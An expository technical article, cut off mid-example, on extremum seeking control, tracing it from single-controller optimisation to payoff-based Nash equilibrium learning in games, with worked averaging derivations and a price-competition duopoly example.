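# Extremum Seeking Control as a Learning Rule for Players in Games

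## Games, equilibria and what each player can measure

Extremum seeking is a control engineering method for finding the best setting of a system that nobody has a formula for. The controller adds a small, known variation to its input, measures how the output responds, and shifts the input in whichever direction raises the output. The method began as a tool for one controller with one quantity to maximise. Around 2010, control theorists began studying groups of decision makers who all use it at once, each trying to maximise a payoff that also depends on what the others do.

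Players often see their own results without knowing how those results depend on everyone's choices. A firm sets a price and sees its profit, but has no equation for how customers divide between it and its rivals. A driver knows how long the trip took, but not how travel times depend on everyone's choice of route. Tatarenko and Kamgarpour (2019), in *Learning Nash Equilibria in Monotone Games*, give the traffic example, along with electricity users whose prices depend on what other users do. Each player can adjust, look at the result and adjust again. Whether a group of players doing this settles down, and where, depends on the game.

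### Equilibrium and the pseudogradient

A game here has N players. Player i picks a real number u_i, its action, and receives a payoff J_i(u_1, …, u_N), which it tries to maximise. In much of the literature, players minimise costs instead, which only flips signs. The actions are continuous quantities, such as prices or positions, so players can adjust them by small amounts.

Hold everyone else's action fixed, and the action that maximises J_i is player i's best response. A Nash equilibrium is a set of actions u∗ at which every player is already playing its best response to the rest:

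J_i(u∗_i, u∗_−i) ≥ J_i(u_i, u∗_−i) for every player i and every alternative u_i,

where u_−i stands for the actions of all players except i. No player gains by changing its own action alone. The players might still all gain by moving together; the definition ignores that possibility.

The main tool for finding such points is the pseudogradient, a term that goes back to Rosen (1965), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*. It collects each player's derivative of its own payoff with respect to its own action:

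F(u) = (∂J_1/∂u_1, ∂J_2/∂u_2, …, ∂J_N/∂u_N).

A gradient contains all the partial derivatives of one function. The pseudogradient takes one partial derivative from each of N different functions, and in general it is not the gradient of any single function. Players who follow it can therefore cycle, which cannot happen when they climb the gradient of a single function.

At an equilibrium in the interior of the allowed actions, every entry of F is zero. If ∂J_i/∂u_i were positive, player i would gain from a slightly larger action, and if it were negative, from a slightly smaller one. (At the edge of the allowed range the argument fails, because a player may want to go further and be unable to.)

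The converse needs a further assumption, because a slope is also zero at a minimum. For example, if J_1 = u_1² − u_1u_2, player 1's slope is zero at (0, 0), but 0 is its worst possible reply to u_2 = 0. The usual assumption is that each J_i is concave in player i's own action, whatever the others do. Any point where player i's slope is zero is then a maximum over its own action, so the zeros of F are exactly the interior equilibria. *Distributed Algorithms for the Computation of Noncooperative Equilibria* (Li and Basar, 1987) relies on the same fact for players that minimize costs.

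### Three levels of information

The best-informed player knows the formula for its own payoff and sees the others' actions, so it can compute its best response directly. Li and Basar analysed two players who do this in turn. Each needs to know the other's latest tentative decision, but not the other's cost function. In their test case, a "fish war" between two countries that draw on one stock, the players reached the equilibrium catches of 0.3 and 0.9 to four significant figures in 26 rounds. A gradient method with small steps, starting from 0.2 for both countries, had reached only about 0.22 for each after 65 rounds, and some larger step sizes made it diverge.

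A player may instead know only its own slope, ∂J_i/∂u_i, at the current actions. *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* (Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry, 2018) studies players who receive this slope exactly and players who receive it with zero-mean noise. The slope depends on everyone's actions, so a player who computes it from a formula has to observe them all, as *Distributed Omniscient Observers for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out for the standard algorithm. Occasionally a player can measure the slope directly. In a market simulation in *An extremum seeking algorithm for monotone Nash equilibrium problems* (Krilašević and Grammatico, 2021), a regulator sets a price to balance supply and demand, and the regulator's slope is the gap between the two, which it can measure.

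In extremum seeking, a player knows only its own action and the payoff it just measured. It has no formula for any payoff, including its own. Oliveira, Krstić and Başar (2024) stress in *Extremum and Nash Equilibrium Seeking with Delays and PDEs* that the player also can't see the other players' actions or payoffs. A learning rule that uses only a player's own actions and measured payoffs is called payoff-based.

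A single payoff measurement doesn't show a player which way to change its action, so the player has to vary the action deliberately and estimate the slope from how the payoff responds. This puts the player in roughly the same position as one who knows the slope. *Deception in Nash Equilibrium Seeking* (Tang, Javed and colleagues, 2024) states that when the perturbations are small and their frequencies are fast and distinct, the players follow the pseudogradient up to an error of the order of the perturbation amplitude. What extremum seeking can achieve in a game therefore depends on how players who know their slopes would behave.

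### Gradient play on a two-player example

Those better-informed players follow gradient play:

du_i/dt = k_i ∂J_i/∂u_i, with a rate k_i > 0 for each player.

Each climbs its own payoff as if the others stood still, while the others are climbing too. The smallest case that shows what can happen is a quadratic game with two players:

J_1 = −½u_1² + b u_1u_2,  J_2 = −½u_2² + c u_1u_2.

Both payoffs are concave in the player's own action, and (0, 0) is a Nash equilibrium for every b and c. (Linear terms would move the equilibrium and change nothing else.) With both rates equal to one, gradient play is

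du_1/dt = −u_1 + b u_2,  du_2/dt = c u_1 − u_2.

The players' behaviour depends on the matrix H with rows (−1, b) and (c, −1). Its entry in row i and column j is the second derivative ∂²J_i/∂u_i∂u_j, the rate at which player i's slope ∂J_i/∂u_i changes with player j's action. The players converge to the equilibrium when every eigenvalue of H has a negative real part. The eigenvalues here are −1 ± √(bc), so the players converge when bc < 1.

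| b | c | Eigenvalues | Gradient play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 and −1.5 | converges |
| 3 | 0.2 | about −0.23 and −1.77 | converges |
| 2 | −2 | −1 ± 2i | spirals in |
| 2 | 2 | 1 and −3 | runs away |

In the last row's game, u_1 = u_2 = 0 is an equilibrium because neither player can do better than 0 when the other plays 0. But if both start at 0.1, each has a positive slope of −0.1 + 0.2, so both move up, which gives each a reason to move up further. Mazumdar and colleagues prove that, with probability one, gradient players who start at random do not converge to unstable equilibria of this kind.

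In *Stability of Gradient Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games*, Chasnov, Calderone and colleagues (2020) show that a point in a two-player game with scalar actions is stable exactly when the sum of the diagonal entries of H is negative and its determinant is positive. They also show the opposite failure, in which a point attracts the players but is not an equilibrium. In one of their examples, H has rows (0.4, −1) and (1, −1). Player 1's payoff curves upward in its own action, so player 1 is at a local minimum, and player 2's reactions hold it there. If player 2 is slowed to a hundredth of its speed, the point stops attracting. By contrast, a stable Nash equilibrium in these scalar games stays stable at any pair of rates, though this is not guaranteed with vector actions. Requiring each player's payoff to be concave in its own action rules out the false attractors, but preventing the runaway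 case requires a limit on how strongly the players affect each other.

### Diagonal dominance and monotonicity

Diagonal dominance is the limit that is easiest to check. For each player i,

Σ_{j≠i} |∂²J_i/∂u_i∂u_j| < |∂²J_i/∂u_i²|,

which means that a player's own action moves its slope more than the actions of all the others put together. For quadratic payoffs, Oliveira and colleagues use this condition to show that H is invertible and the equilibrium therefore unique. If the diagonal entries are also negative, all the eigenvalues have negative real parts and gradient play converges at any choice of rates. In the table only the first row passes. The second and third rows converge anyway, so dominance is sufficient and a good deal stricter than necessary.

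Strong monotonicity works with distances. A game is strongly monotone if there is a constant κ > 0 such that, for any two action profiles u and v,

(u − v)·(F(u) − F(v)) ≤ −κ |u − v|².

(With costs in place of payoffs, the inequality becomes ≥ κ|u − v|².) If gradient play runs from two different starts with all rates equal to one, the left-hand side is the rate of change of half the squared distance between the two paths, so that distance shrinks at least as fast as e^(−κt). If one path stays at the equilibrium, the other converges to it from any starting point. *Nested Extremum Seeking Converges to Stackelberg Equilibrium* (2026) proves the one-variable version and builds on it.

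In the example, strong monotonicity requires |b + c| < 2. The game in the third row of the table easily meets this condition because its two couplings cancel. One player chases while the other retreats, which rotates the pair without driving it outwards. The game in the second row is not strongly monotone. A game can also be diagonally dominant without being strongly monotone, as when player 1 has curvature −1 and coupling 0.9, and player 2 has curvature −10 and coupling 9. This is the strongly monotone game with b = c = 0.9, except that player 2's payoff is measured in a unit ten times smaller.

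The classical uniqueness condition, from Rosen's 1965 paper, removes this dependence on units. It requires positive weights r_1, …, r_N such that, for any two different profiles,

Σ r_i (u_i − v_i)(F_i(u) − F_i(v)) < 0.

Rosen called this condition diagonal strict concavity. *Methodologies for Analyzing Equilibria in Wireless Games* (2009) restates his theorem that the condition guarantees exactly one equilibrium if each player's action set is compact and convex and each payoff is continuous and concave in the player's own action. Rosen also gave differential equations for how the players' strategies change and proved that the strategies converge to that equilibrium from every starting point. Authors still use the result. For example, *The Game of Marginal Utilities* (2026) establishes existence and uniqueness by checking the condition with all weights equal to one. In the two-player example,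 suitable weights exist if and only if bc < 1, so the condition holds in exactly the cases that converge. For the second row of the table, weights of 1 and 15 work.

Li and Basar called Rosen's unweighted condition more restrictive than their own condition for best-response iteration, which in the example is |bc| < 1. That is right when b and c have the same sign, but for b = 2 and c = −2, Rosen's condition holds and theirs fails. Gradient play then spirals in to the equilibrium, while players who jump to their best responses overshoot and diverge despite having more information, multiplying the error by −4 every round.

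A merely monotone game satisfies the distance inequality with κ = 0: the pseudogradient never pushes two profiles apart, but it need not pull them together. Krilašević and Grammatico simulate the standard example, whose equilibrium is at (2, −3). In payoff form it is

J_1 = −(u_1 − 2)(u_2 + 3),  J_2 = (u_1 − 2)(u_2 + 3).

The diagonal of H is zero and its eigenvalues are ±i, so gradient play circles the equilibrium at a constant distance. Standard extremum seeking also circled, both in its original form and with an added filter. Tatarenko and Kamgarpour point out that strong monotonicity fails whenever a player's objective is linear in its own action, as it is here, and also when constraints couple the players' allowed actions. They add that a merely monotone game with concave payoffs may have no equilibrium unless, for instance, the action sets are compact.

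### What a convergence theorem promises

Rosen's convergence result for gradient play is global, meaning that it holds from every starting point. Guarantees for payoff-based rules are weaker. In *Nash Equilibrium Seeking with Infinitely-Many Players*, Frihauf, Krstic and Başar (2011) prove only local convergence and expect semi-global convergence at best, which they attribute to the lack of a model.

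A local result covers players who start close enough to the equilibrium, usually without specifying how close they must be. If a game has several stable equilibria, a local result can hold at each of them, and which one the players reach depends on where they start.

A semi-global result covers any bounded set of starting points, however large, provided that the players tune their rule to suit that set. A larger set may require a smaller amplitude or a slower update. In Krilašević and Grammatico's definition, the players choose the tuning parameters in a fixed order, making each one small enough given those already chosen. The theorem guarantees that such values exist but does not provide them, and a player who lacks the payoff formulas cannot calculate them in advance.

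Practical convergence means that the players reach a neighbourhood of the equilibrium and stay in it. Tuning can make that neighbourhood as small as desired but cannot shrink it to a point, partly because a player who keeps varying its action to measure a slope never holds that action constant. Smaller variations leave a smaller residual error, but they also slow the player down. In the scheme of Frihauf and colleagues, the guaranteed speed of convergence scales with the square of the perturbation amplitude, so players who halve their perturbations to settle closer to the equilibrium take about four times as long to get there, unless they raise their update gains to compensate.

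## Extremum seeking with one decision maker, 1922 to 2006

With a single player, the pseudogradient is an ordinary derivative, and a player who follows it increases their payoff. The difficulty is obtaining that derivative from payoff measurements alone. Engineers had a method for this by 1922, and control theorists proved in 2000 that it works.

### Decades of use before a proof

In 1922 the French engineer Maurice Leblanc described a way to send electric power from an overhead line to a tram without contact. The changing air gap between the line and the tram pulled the circuit away from resonance, so the tram had to keep adjusting an onboard inductance to draw the most power. Oliveira (2026), in *Extremum Seeking Control*, writes that Leblanc's scheme already contained the essential parts of the modern method, a sinusoidal perturbation and an integrator. Oliveira also counts it among the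 earliest known implementations, but according to Tan, Moase and colleagues (2010), in *Extremum Seeking From 1922 To 2010*, Leblanc's paper contains no analysis or practical test, and he may never have built the device.

Soviet researchers worked on the idea during the Second World War. In 1951 Draper and Li introduced it to English-language readers with a controller that adjusted a combustion engine's ignition timing to maximize its power. Many variants followed over the next two decades under names such as "hill-climbing systems". Their designers described the algorithms and how well they performed, but rarely worked out under what conditions they would converge. Theorists then moved on to other kinds of adaptive control, while industrial use of extremum seeking kept growing.

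Krstic and Wang (2000), in *Stability of extremum seeking feedback for general nonlinear dynamic systems*, gave the first stability proof for the classic scheme, which they had presented at a conference in 1997. Earlier analyses had treated the system under control as a fixed function, at most with a linear dynamic block attached. Krstic and Wang allowed a general nonlinear system, even one that is unstable without feedback. Using Google Scholar, Tan, Moase and colleagues counted more publications on extremum seeking between 2000 and 2009 than in all the years before.

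### How the derivative survives averaging

Suppose the unknown payoff is a quadratic function with its maximum at u∗:

f(u) = f∗ + ½ f'' (u − u∗)², with f'' < 0.

The controller knows none of the three constants. It keeps a running estimate û of the best input, and it does three things continuously:

1. It applies u = û + a sin(ωt), the estimate plus a small perturbation.
2. It measures f(u) and multiplies the measurement by the same a sin(ωt). This is demodulation.
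3. It integrates the product with a gain k, so that dû/dt = k a sin(ωt) f(u).

Write e = û − u∗ for the error of the estimate. Substituting the quadratic gives

de/dt = k a sin(ωt) [f∗ + ½ f'' (e + a sin(ωt))²].

Expanding the square gives four terms. If ω is high, e hardly changes during one cycle of the perturbation, so each term can be averaged over a cycle with e held constant.

| Term | Average over one cycle |
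|---|---|
| k a f∗ sin(ωt) | 0 |
| ½ k a f'' e² sin(ωt) | 0 |
| k a² f'' e sin²(ωt) | ½ k a² f'' e |
| ½ k a³ f'' sin³(ωt) | 0 |

The sine and its cube are negative for half of each cycle and cancel themselves out. The squared sine is never negative and averages ½. Since f'' e is the derivative of f at û, the average system is

dû/dt = ½ k a² f'(û).

This is gradient ascent without a formula for the gradient. The error shrinks exponentially at the rate k a² |f''| / 2. The designer must know whether the extremum is a maximum or a minimum, because k must be negative for a minimum.

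Demodulation works because the payoff responds differently on the two sides of the peak. When û is to the left of the peak, a larger input raises the payoff, so the payoff rises and falls with the perturbation and the product is positive on average. When û is to the right, the payoff falls as the perturbation rises, so the product is negative on average. When û is exactly at the peak, the payoff dips twice per cycle, once on each side, and the product averages zero.

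For f(u) = −(u − 2)², with a = 0.2 and k = 5, the second derivative is f'' = −2, so the rate is 5 × 0.04 × 2 / 2 = 0.2 per second and the time constant is 5 seconds. If û starts at 0, the average error falls from 2 to about 0.74 after 5 seconds and to about 0.1 after 15. The applied input keeps oscillating by 0.2 on either side of the estimate, which lowers the average payoff by 0.02 even when the estimate is perfect.

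If the function is not quadratic, the average system follows a weighted average of the slope over the interval from û − a to û + a, with most of the weight near the middle. If one side of the peak is steeper than the other, the estimate settles slightly to one side of the maximum. To leading order the offset is a² f''' / (8|f''|), so halving the amplitude a cuts the offset to a quarter.

### Choosing the amplitude, gain and frequency

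The three terms that average to zero still push û back and forth within each cycle. In the example at û = 0, the payoff is about −4, so the product swings between roughly −4 and 4 per second, while the useful drift is only 0.4 per second. Integrating this swing leaves a ripple of amplitude 4/ω in the estimate. The amplitude is 0.04 at ω = 100 radians per second and 0.4 at ω = 10, which is twice that of the perturbation.

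The same function with other settings shows what each choice costs:

| a | k | Time constant | Lasting oscillation of the input | Ripple in û at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 5 s | ±0.2 | 4/ω |
| 0.1 | 5 | 20 s | ±0.1 | 2/ω |
| 0.1 | 20 | 5 s | ±0.1 | 8/ω |

Halving the amplitude and quadrupling the gain keeps the speed the same but doubles both the ripple and the effect of measurement noise, which enters the update multiplied by k a. A higher frequency removes the extra ripple. For the quadratic case, Oliveira guarantees that the input approaches the optimum exponentially, up to errors of the order of a and 1/ω, if ω is high enough and the input starts close enough to the optimum.

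Adding a constant to the payoff doesn't change the average drift, but it can make the ripple much larger. For example, adding 100 to f(u) = −(u − 2)² raises the ripple at û = 0 from 4/ω to 96/ω. The scheme of Krstic and Wang therefore uses a high-pass filter to remove the constant part of the measurement before the multiplication, then smooths the product with a low-pass filter. *On non-local stability properties of extremum seeking control* (Tan, Nešić and Mareels, 2006) removes both filters and shows that the integrator and the perturbation suffice.

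Outside disturbances also average out if they are uncorrelated with the perturbation. A disturbance that oscillates in step with the perturbation would be mistaken for a slope and could move the estimate in the wrong direction. In a game, the other players' perturbations are disturbances of this kind, so players who use sine waves need distinct frequencies.

Perturbations other than sine waves can work, including random signals. In an overview also titled *Extremum Seeking Control*, Nešić reports that for a static function, convergence speed is proportional to the perturbation's power. A square wave has twice the power of a sine wave of the same amplitude, and no other waveform of that amplitude and frequency gives faster convergence.

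### When the measured system takes time to respond

In the derivation, the payoff responds instantly to the input. An engine's power takes a moment to settle after a change in ignition timing. Control engineers call such a system the plant and describe it with an internal state x:

dx/dt = g(x, u),  y = h(x),

where y is the measured output. If the controller holds u constant, the plant settles to a state ℓ(u) and the output settles to Q(u) = h(ℓ(u)). The controller wants the maximum of Q, but y equals Q(u) only once the plant has settled.

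A perturbation that is too fast for the plant makes the slope estimate wrong. Suppose the input passes through a simple lag with time constant τ before it affects the payoff. The lag shrinks and delays the perturbation, so for small perturbations demodulation yields the true slope divided by 1 + ω²τ². The estimate is about 1% too low at ωτ = 0.1 and half the true slope at ωτ = 1. This error only slows the controller. But two such lags in series multiply the slope by (1 − ω²τ²)/(1 + ω²τ²)², which is negative when ωτ > 1, so the controller moves away from the maximum.

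The method therefore needs three well-separated speeds. The plant must be the fastest, so that it nearly keeps up with the perturbation. The perturbation comes next, and learning must be slow enough that many perturbation cycles pass before û changes much.

Tan, Moase and colleagues work through an example that resembles the search for an engine's best valve timing. Their plant has a time constant of 0.01 seconds. They use a = 0.1, a gain equivalent to k = 0.1, and ω = 10, which gives a perturbation period of about 0.6 seconds. The payoff has two peaks, and its curvature near the higher one is about −2, so the averaging formula gives a learning time constant of about 1,000 seconds. In their simulations, the estimate climbed to a nearby peak, which was not always the higher one. A tenfold increase in gain sped up the learning, but small oscillations appeared as the learning speed approached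 that of the perturbation. When they raised the gain another tenfold, adding filters reduced the oscillations without changing the speed of convergence.

Averaging alone doesn't cover this case, because the state of the plant is not a slow variable that stays nearly constant over a cycle. The proofs first remove the plant with singular perturbation theory, a set of results for systems in which one part moves much faster than the rest. Tan, Nešić and Mareels measure time by the phase of the perturbation, σ = ωt, which turns the plant equation into

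ω dx/dσ = g(x, u).

As ω gets smaller, the plant settles in a smaller fraction of a cycle. In the limit ω = 0, the equation reduces to g(x, u) = 0, so x = ℓ(u) at every moment and the output is exactly Q(u). This is the static problem with Q in place of f, and averaging turns it into gradient ascent on Q. The singular perturbation theorems guarantee that the real system stays close to this idealised one when ω is small but positive.

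The plant also puts an upper limit on ω, and learning has to be slower than that limit. For a static function, by contrast, a higher ω is always better in principle.

### From a local guarantee to a semi-global one

The 2000 theorem is local. Krstic and Wang assume that Q has a maximum and that the plant can be stabilised near each of its equilibria. Tan, Nešić and Mareels point out in the 2005 conference version of their paper that Krstic and Wang don't specify how close to the optimum the controller must start. An engineer who switches on the controller at an arbitrary setting can't tell whether the guarantee applies.

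Tan, Nešić and Mareels obtained a semi-global guarantee by assuming more. In their main theorem, the plant settles from any initial state for every constant input, and the slope of Q points towards the maximum from everywhere:

Q'(u∗ + z) z < 0 for every z ≠ 0.

This rules out other peaks and flat stretches away from the maximum. If the assumptions hold only in a bounded region, a similar result holds for that region.

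Tan, Nešić and Mareels write the gain as k = ωδK, where K is a fixed constant and δ measures how fast learning is relative to the perturbation. The engineer first makes a and δ small enough for the intended starting points and final error, and then makes ω small enough for those values of a and δ. Reducing any of the three lowers a²k, which governs the guaranteed speed of convergence, so a larger set of starting points or a smaller final error means slower learning. In the conference version, they add that the proofs yield numerical estimates of suitable settings, but that these estimates are typically very conservative.

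In the quadratic example, distant starts require caution because the ripple at a distance D from the peak is k a D²/ω, which grows with the square of the distance. With a = 0.2, k = 5 and ω = 100, a start at distance 2 gives a ripple of 0.04, but a start at distance 20 gives a ripple of 4. For a static function, the controller can raise ω tenfold without losing speed, which cuts the second ripple to 0.4, the same fraction of the distance as in the first case. When a plant limits ω, the controller has to lower k or a instead.

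Tan, Nešić and Mareels illustrate the trade-off with the plant dx/dt = −x + u² + 4u and output y = −(x + 4)², whose best input is −2. Starting from û = 0 with a = 0.3, δ = 0.5 and ω = 0.5, the system converged close to the optimum. Doubling the amplitude a made it converge faster, but to a much larger neighbourhood of the optimum. Raising δ to 0.75 also sped up convergence, but the system became unstable at δ = 1.4 or more.

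Amplitude has a larger effect in this example than it usually does. The steady-state output is Q(u) = −(u + 2)⁴, which has zero curvature at its maximum, whereas the theorem assumes negative curvature there. If the plant settles quickly enough, averaging gives a convergence rate of 3ka⁴/2 near the maximum, so doubling the amplitude makes convergence there sixteen times faster instead of the usual four.

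The same paper examines a payoff that breaks the single-peak assumption, a fourth-degree polynomial with a small peak at −1, a dip at 1 and its highest peak at 20. With a = 0.1, the average system gets stuck near −1 whenever it starts below about 1. With a = 2.1, it ends up near 20 from those starts too, because the perturbation spans the dip and the slope averaged over that span stays positive until close to the highest peak. The estimate settles about 0.11 short of the true maximum, and the input keeps swinging by 2.1 on either side of the estimate.

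A controller can avoid that lasting oscillation by starting with a large amplitude and gradually shrinking it. This resembles simulated annealing, an optimisation method that begins with large random moves and slowly reduces them. Nešić describes such a scheme and reports conditions under which it finds the highest peak. The amplitude has to shrink more slowly than the controller updates its estimate, so the scheme adds a fourth speed, slower than the other three.

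## The first convergence proofs for games, 2010 to 2012

When several players use extremum seeking at once, each player's perturbations also change the payoffs that the others measure. In *Nash Equilibrium Seeking in Noncooperative Games*, Frihauf, Krstić and Başar (2012) proved that the players can still converge to a Nash equilibrium by measuring only their own payoffs. The three researchers had presented parts of the work at conferences since 2010. Oliveira and colleagues, who include Krstić and Başar, trace the use of extremum seeking by competing players to this paper. Pan and Özgüner had earlier designed a sliding-mode controller for games with linear dynamics and quadratic performance indices. It makes each player's index follow a decreasing target.

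### From the update rule to the pseudogradient

Each player runs the single-player scheme on its own payoff:

u_i = û_i + μ_i,  μ_i = a_i sin(ω_i t + φ_i),  dû_i/dt = k_i μ_i J_i.

The phase φ_i sets where in its cycle the perturbation starts. Player i picks its own amplitude, frequency and gain. The other players' actions affect player i's updates only through J_i, the number player i measures.

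If the payoffs are quadratic, a second-order expansion around the estimates gives that number exactly:

J_i(û + μ) = J_i(û) + Σ_j (∂J_i/∂u_j) μ_j + ½ Σ_j Σ_l (∂²J_i/∂u_j∂u_l) μ_j μ_l.

The update rule multiplies this by μ_i. As in the single-player case, averaging then replaces each product of sine waves with its mean.

| Product | Average |
|---|---|
| μ_i | 0 |
| μ_i² | a_i²/2 |
| μ_i μ_j, with j ≠ i | 0 if ω_i ≠ ω_j |
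| μ_i μ_j μ_l | 0 unless one frequency is double another or the sum of two others |

With suitable frequencies, only the second row survives, and the average system is

dû_i/dt = (k_i a_i² / 2) ∂J_i/∂u_i.

This is gradient play with the rate k_i a_i²/2. Player j's perturbation changes player i's payoff at player j's frequency, so the effect is uncorrelated with μ_i and demodulation removes it. The level of player j's action still affects player i's update, because the derivative depends on all the players' estimates. Player i therefore reacts to the other players' actions without observing them.

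### Frequencies that keep the players apart

Suppose that players i and j happen to use the same frequency and phase. Then μ_i μ_j = a_i a_j sin²(ωt + φ), which averages a_i a_j/2 instead of zero. The average system for player i becomes

dû_i/dt = (k_i a_i² / 2) [∂J_i/∂u_i + (a_j/a_i) ∂J_i/∂u_j].

Two actions now move the payoff in step, and player i attributes the whole effect to its own action. Shrinking both players' perturbations by the same factor doesn't reduce the error, because the error depends on the ratio of the amplitudes. A player whose amplitude is a tenth of its rival's has an error of ten times the rival's effect on its payoff.

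If the two perturbations have the same frequency but start at different points in the cycle, the extra term is multiplied by the cosine of the phase difference. The term is zero when the perturbations are a quarter of a cycle apart and has the opposite sign when they are half a cycle apart. A player who knows a rival's frequency can also create such an error on purpose, as Tang and colleagues showed in 2024.

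The theorem for quadratic payoffs therefore requires, for any distinct players i, j and l,

ω_i ≠ ω_j,  2ω_i ≠ ω_j,  ω_i ≠ ω_j + ω_l.

The second and third conditions keep the triple products at zero. Breaking them does less harm than sharing a frequency. The resulting error in the measured slope is proportional to the amplitudes, so smaller perturbations reduce it, and it disappears if all the sine waves start in phase.

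Non-quadratic payoffs introduce products of four sine waves, which add three more conditions: 3ω_i ≠ ω_j, ω_i ≠ 2ω_j + ω_l and 2ω_i ≠ ω_j + ω_l. Players can meet most of the list by keeping their frequencies within one octave, say from 30 to just under 60 radians per second. No frequency in that range is two or three times another, or the sum of two others. Players should still avoid even spacing, since frequencies such as 30, 40 and 50 violate the last condition.

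The ratios between frequencies must also be rational, so that all the perturbations share a common period. This requirement is a technical convenience, because general averaging theory works with long-run averages and does not need a common period.

In practice, nearly equal frequencies matter more than exactly equal ones. When two frequencies are close, the product μ_i μ_j contains a slow beat at their difference, which averages out only if learning is slower than the beat. Players who can't communicate could draw their frequencies at random. An exact match is then practically impossible, but near matches become common as the number of players grows. If ten players draw from a range 30 radians per second wide, the closest two frequencies typically differ by about 0.3 radians per second.

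### The guarantee for quadratic games

Besides the frequency conditions, the quadratic theorem assumes that each payoff is strictly concave in the player's own action and that the game is diagonally dominant. Write e_i = û_i − u∗_i for player i's error. The average system is then linear:

de_i/dt = (k_i a_i² / 2) Σ_j H_ij e_j,

where H_ij is again ∂²J_i/∂u_i∂u_j. Gershgorin's theorem shows why these errors die out. It places every eigenvalue of a matrix inside a disc centred on one of the diagonal entries, whose radius is the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in that row. The diagonal entries here are negative and dominance makes each radius smaller than the distance to zero, so every eigenvalue has a negative real part. Player i's gain and amplitude multiply its whole row, which scales the centre and the radius equally. The players therefore don't have to agree on gains or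 amplitudes.

Averaging theory carries this result over to the real system, with its perturbations. If the frequencies are high enough and the players start close enough to the equilibrium, then

|u(t) − u∗| ≤ M e^(−mt) |u(0) − u∗| + terms of order a and 1/ω,

where a is the largest amplitude and ω the lowest frequency. This is what local exponential convergence to a neighbourhood means. The first term shrinks by the same factor in every second, while the remaining terms never fade. They cover the perturbations themselves, which continue for ever, and the ripple that demodulation leaves in the estimates.

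M can exceed one because the players' combined error may grow at first. Frihauf and colleagues prove a similar bound for the squared error in their 2011 paper on games with infinitely many players, where M is the ratio of the largest k a² among the players to the smallest. A few players who learn much faster or slower than the rest therefore increase M and loosen the bound for everyone.

The theorem is local because its proof uses standard local averaging theory. In the quadratic case, the average system is linear and shrinks errors of any size at the same rate, so the players can converge from farther away than the theorem guarantees. Frihauf and colleagues describe this convergence as semi-global. As with a single player, starting farther from the equilibrium requires higher frequencies or slower learning.

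The lasting oscillation is harder to avoid. In *Seeking Nash Equilibrium in Non-Cooperative Differential Games*, Zahedi, Khayatian and colleagues (2020) let each player adapt the amplitude of its oscillation, which decays exponentially to zero. They report faster convergence with no oscillation at the end. Under the plain rule, a player who shrank its amplitude too early would stall, because its learning speed is proportional to the square of the amplitude.

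Frihauf, Krstic and Basar note that their conditions are the same as those for players who know the model. They don't expect a user to check these conditions, because the payoff functions are unknown. A player can therefore follow the rule correctly but cannot tell whether the theorem applies to its game.

### Two firms that compete on price

The standard example is a duopoly, which both Oliveira and colleagues and Oliveira's *Extremum Seeking Control* use to introduce the method. Two firms sell the same good at prices u_1 and u_2. Customers prefer firm 1 and buy from firm 2 only to the extent that it is cheaper:

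s_2 = (u_1 − u_2)/p,  s_1 = S − s_2.

Here s_1 and s_2 are the firms' sales, S is total demand, and p measures how strongly customers prefer firm 1. Firm i has marginal cost m_i and earns profit J_i = s_i (u_i − m_i). The model applies only while firm 1 charges more than firm 2 and both firms sell something.

Take S = 100, p = 0.2 and marginal costs of 30 for both firms. The slopes are

∂J_1/∂u_1 = 250 − 10u_1 + 5u_2,  ∂J_2/∂u_2 = 150 + 5u_1 − 10u_2.

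Both are zero at u_1 = 43.33 and u_2 = 36.67. Firm 1 then sells 66.7 units for a profit of 888.9, and firm 2 sells 33.3 units for a profit of 222.2. (Both papers print one term of firm 2's profit, m_2u_1, with the wrong sign. The slip doesn't affect the equilibrium prices, because firm 2 doesn't control u_1.)

The matrix H has rows (−10, 5) and (5, −10), so the game is diagonally dominant. Its eigenvalues are −5, for price errors in the same direction, and −15, for price errors in opposite directions. If both firms use k = 5 and a = 0.05, the factor k a²/2 is 0.00625 and the average rates are 0.031 and 0.094 per second. The gap between the prices therefore settles about three times as fast as their overall level.

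If the firms start at prices of 50 and 40, each price in the average system is about 0.8 above its equilibrium value after a minute. The choice of seconds as the time unit is arbitrary, and real shops would have to vary their prices much more slowly, because a change in price has to show up in sales before the perturbation reverses it.

Perturbing its price by 0.05 lowers firm 1's average profit by only about 0.006. The ripple in its estimate is a bigger problem. Near the equilibrium, firm 1 multiplies a profit of about 889 by its perturbation, so the estimate moves up and down at up to 5 × 0.05 × 889 = 222 per second, which leaves a ripple of 222/ω. To keep the ripple below 0.05, firm 1 would need a frequency above 4,400 radians per second. It could instead subtract a constant from the measured profit or use the high-pass filter of the classic single-player scheme, neither of which changes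 the average system.

**Best-response updating.** Better-informed firms could jump straight to their best responses in each round:

u_1 ← ½(u_2 + m_1 + S p),  u_2 ← ½(u_1 + m_2).

The combined error halves every round from any starting prices, so this method converges globally. Starting from prices of 50 and 40, it brings both within 0.01 of the equilibrium in ten rounds. Extremum seeking takes about 200 seconds to bring the average estimates that close, and the prices keep varying by 0.05. Extremum seeking also has a weaker guarantee for this example. Averaging gives a local guarantee, and the methods of Tan, Nešić and Mareels give a semi-global one.

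Best-response updating needs far more information, though. Each firm has to know its own marginal cost and the other firm's last price. Firm 1 also has to know total demand and the strength of customers' preference, which is nearly the whole model. With extremum seeking, each firm has to know only its own profit.

**What happens when the firms share a frequency.** The duopoly also shows how badly a coincidence of frequencies can end. With the same frequency, phase and amplitude, firm 1 follows the sum of its two slopes:

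∂J_1/∂u_1 + ∂J_1/∂u_2 = S − (u_1 − u_2)/p = s_1.

The sum for firm 2 is likewise s_2, so each firm raises its price for as long as it sells anything. With the gains and amplitudes above, the gap between the prices settles at 10, each firm sells 50 units, and both prices climb by 0.31 per second without limit. Total demand in the model is fixed, so neither firm loses customers when both prices rise together. Each firm correctly measures that its profit rises with its price, but this happens only because the other price is rising too. The result looks like collusion, although neither firm knows the other's price.

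Frequencies that are close but different cause a milder form of this problem. At the equilibrium, raising firm 2's price by one unit adds 66.7 to firm 1's profit. If the frequencies differ by 1 radian per second, the beat between them moves firm 1's estimate back and forth by about 0.4, eight times the size of the perturbation. A difference of 5 radians per second cuts this to about 0.08.

### An equilibrium that the players leave

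Some games without diagonal dominance defeat the method. One is the runaway game from the first section, with the payoffs

J_i = −u_i²/2 + 2u_1u_2.

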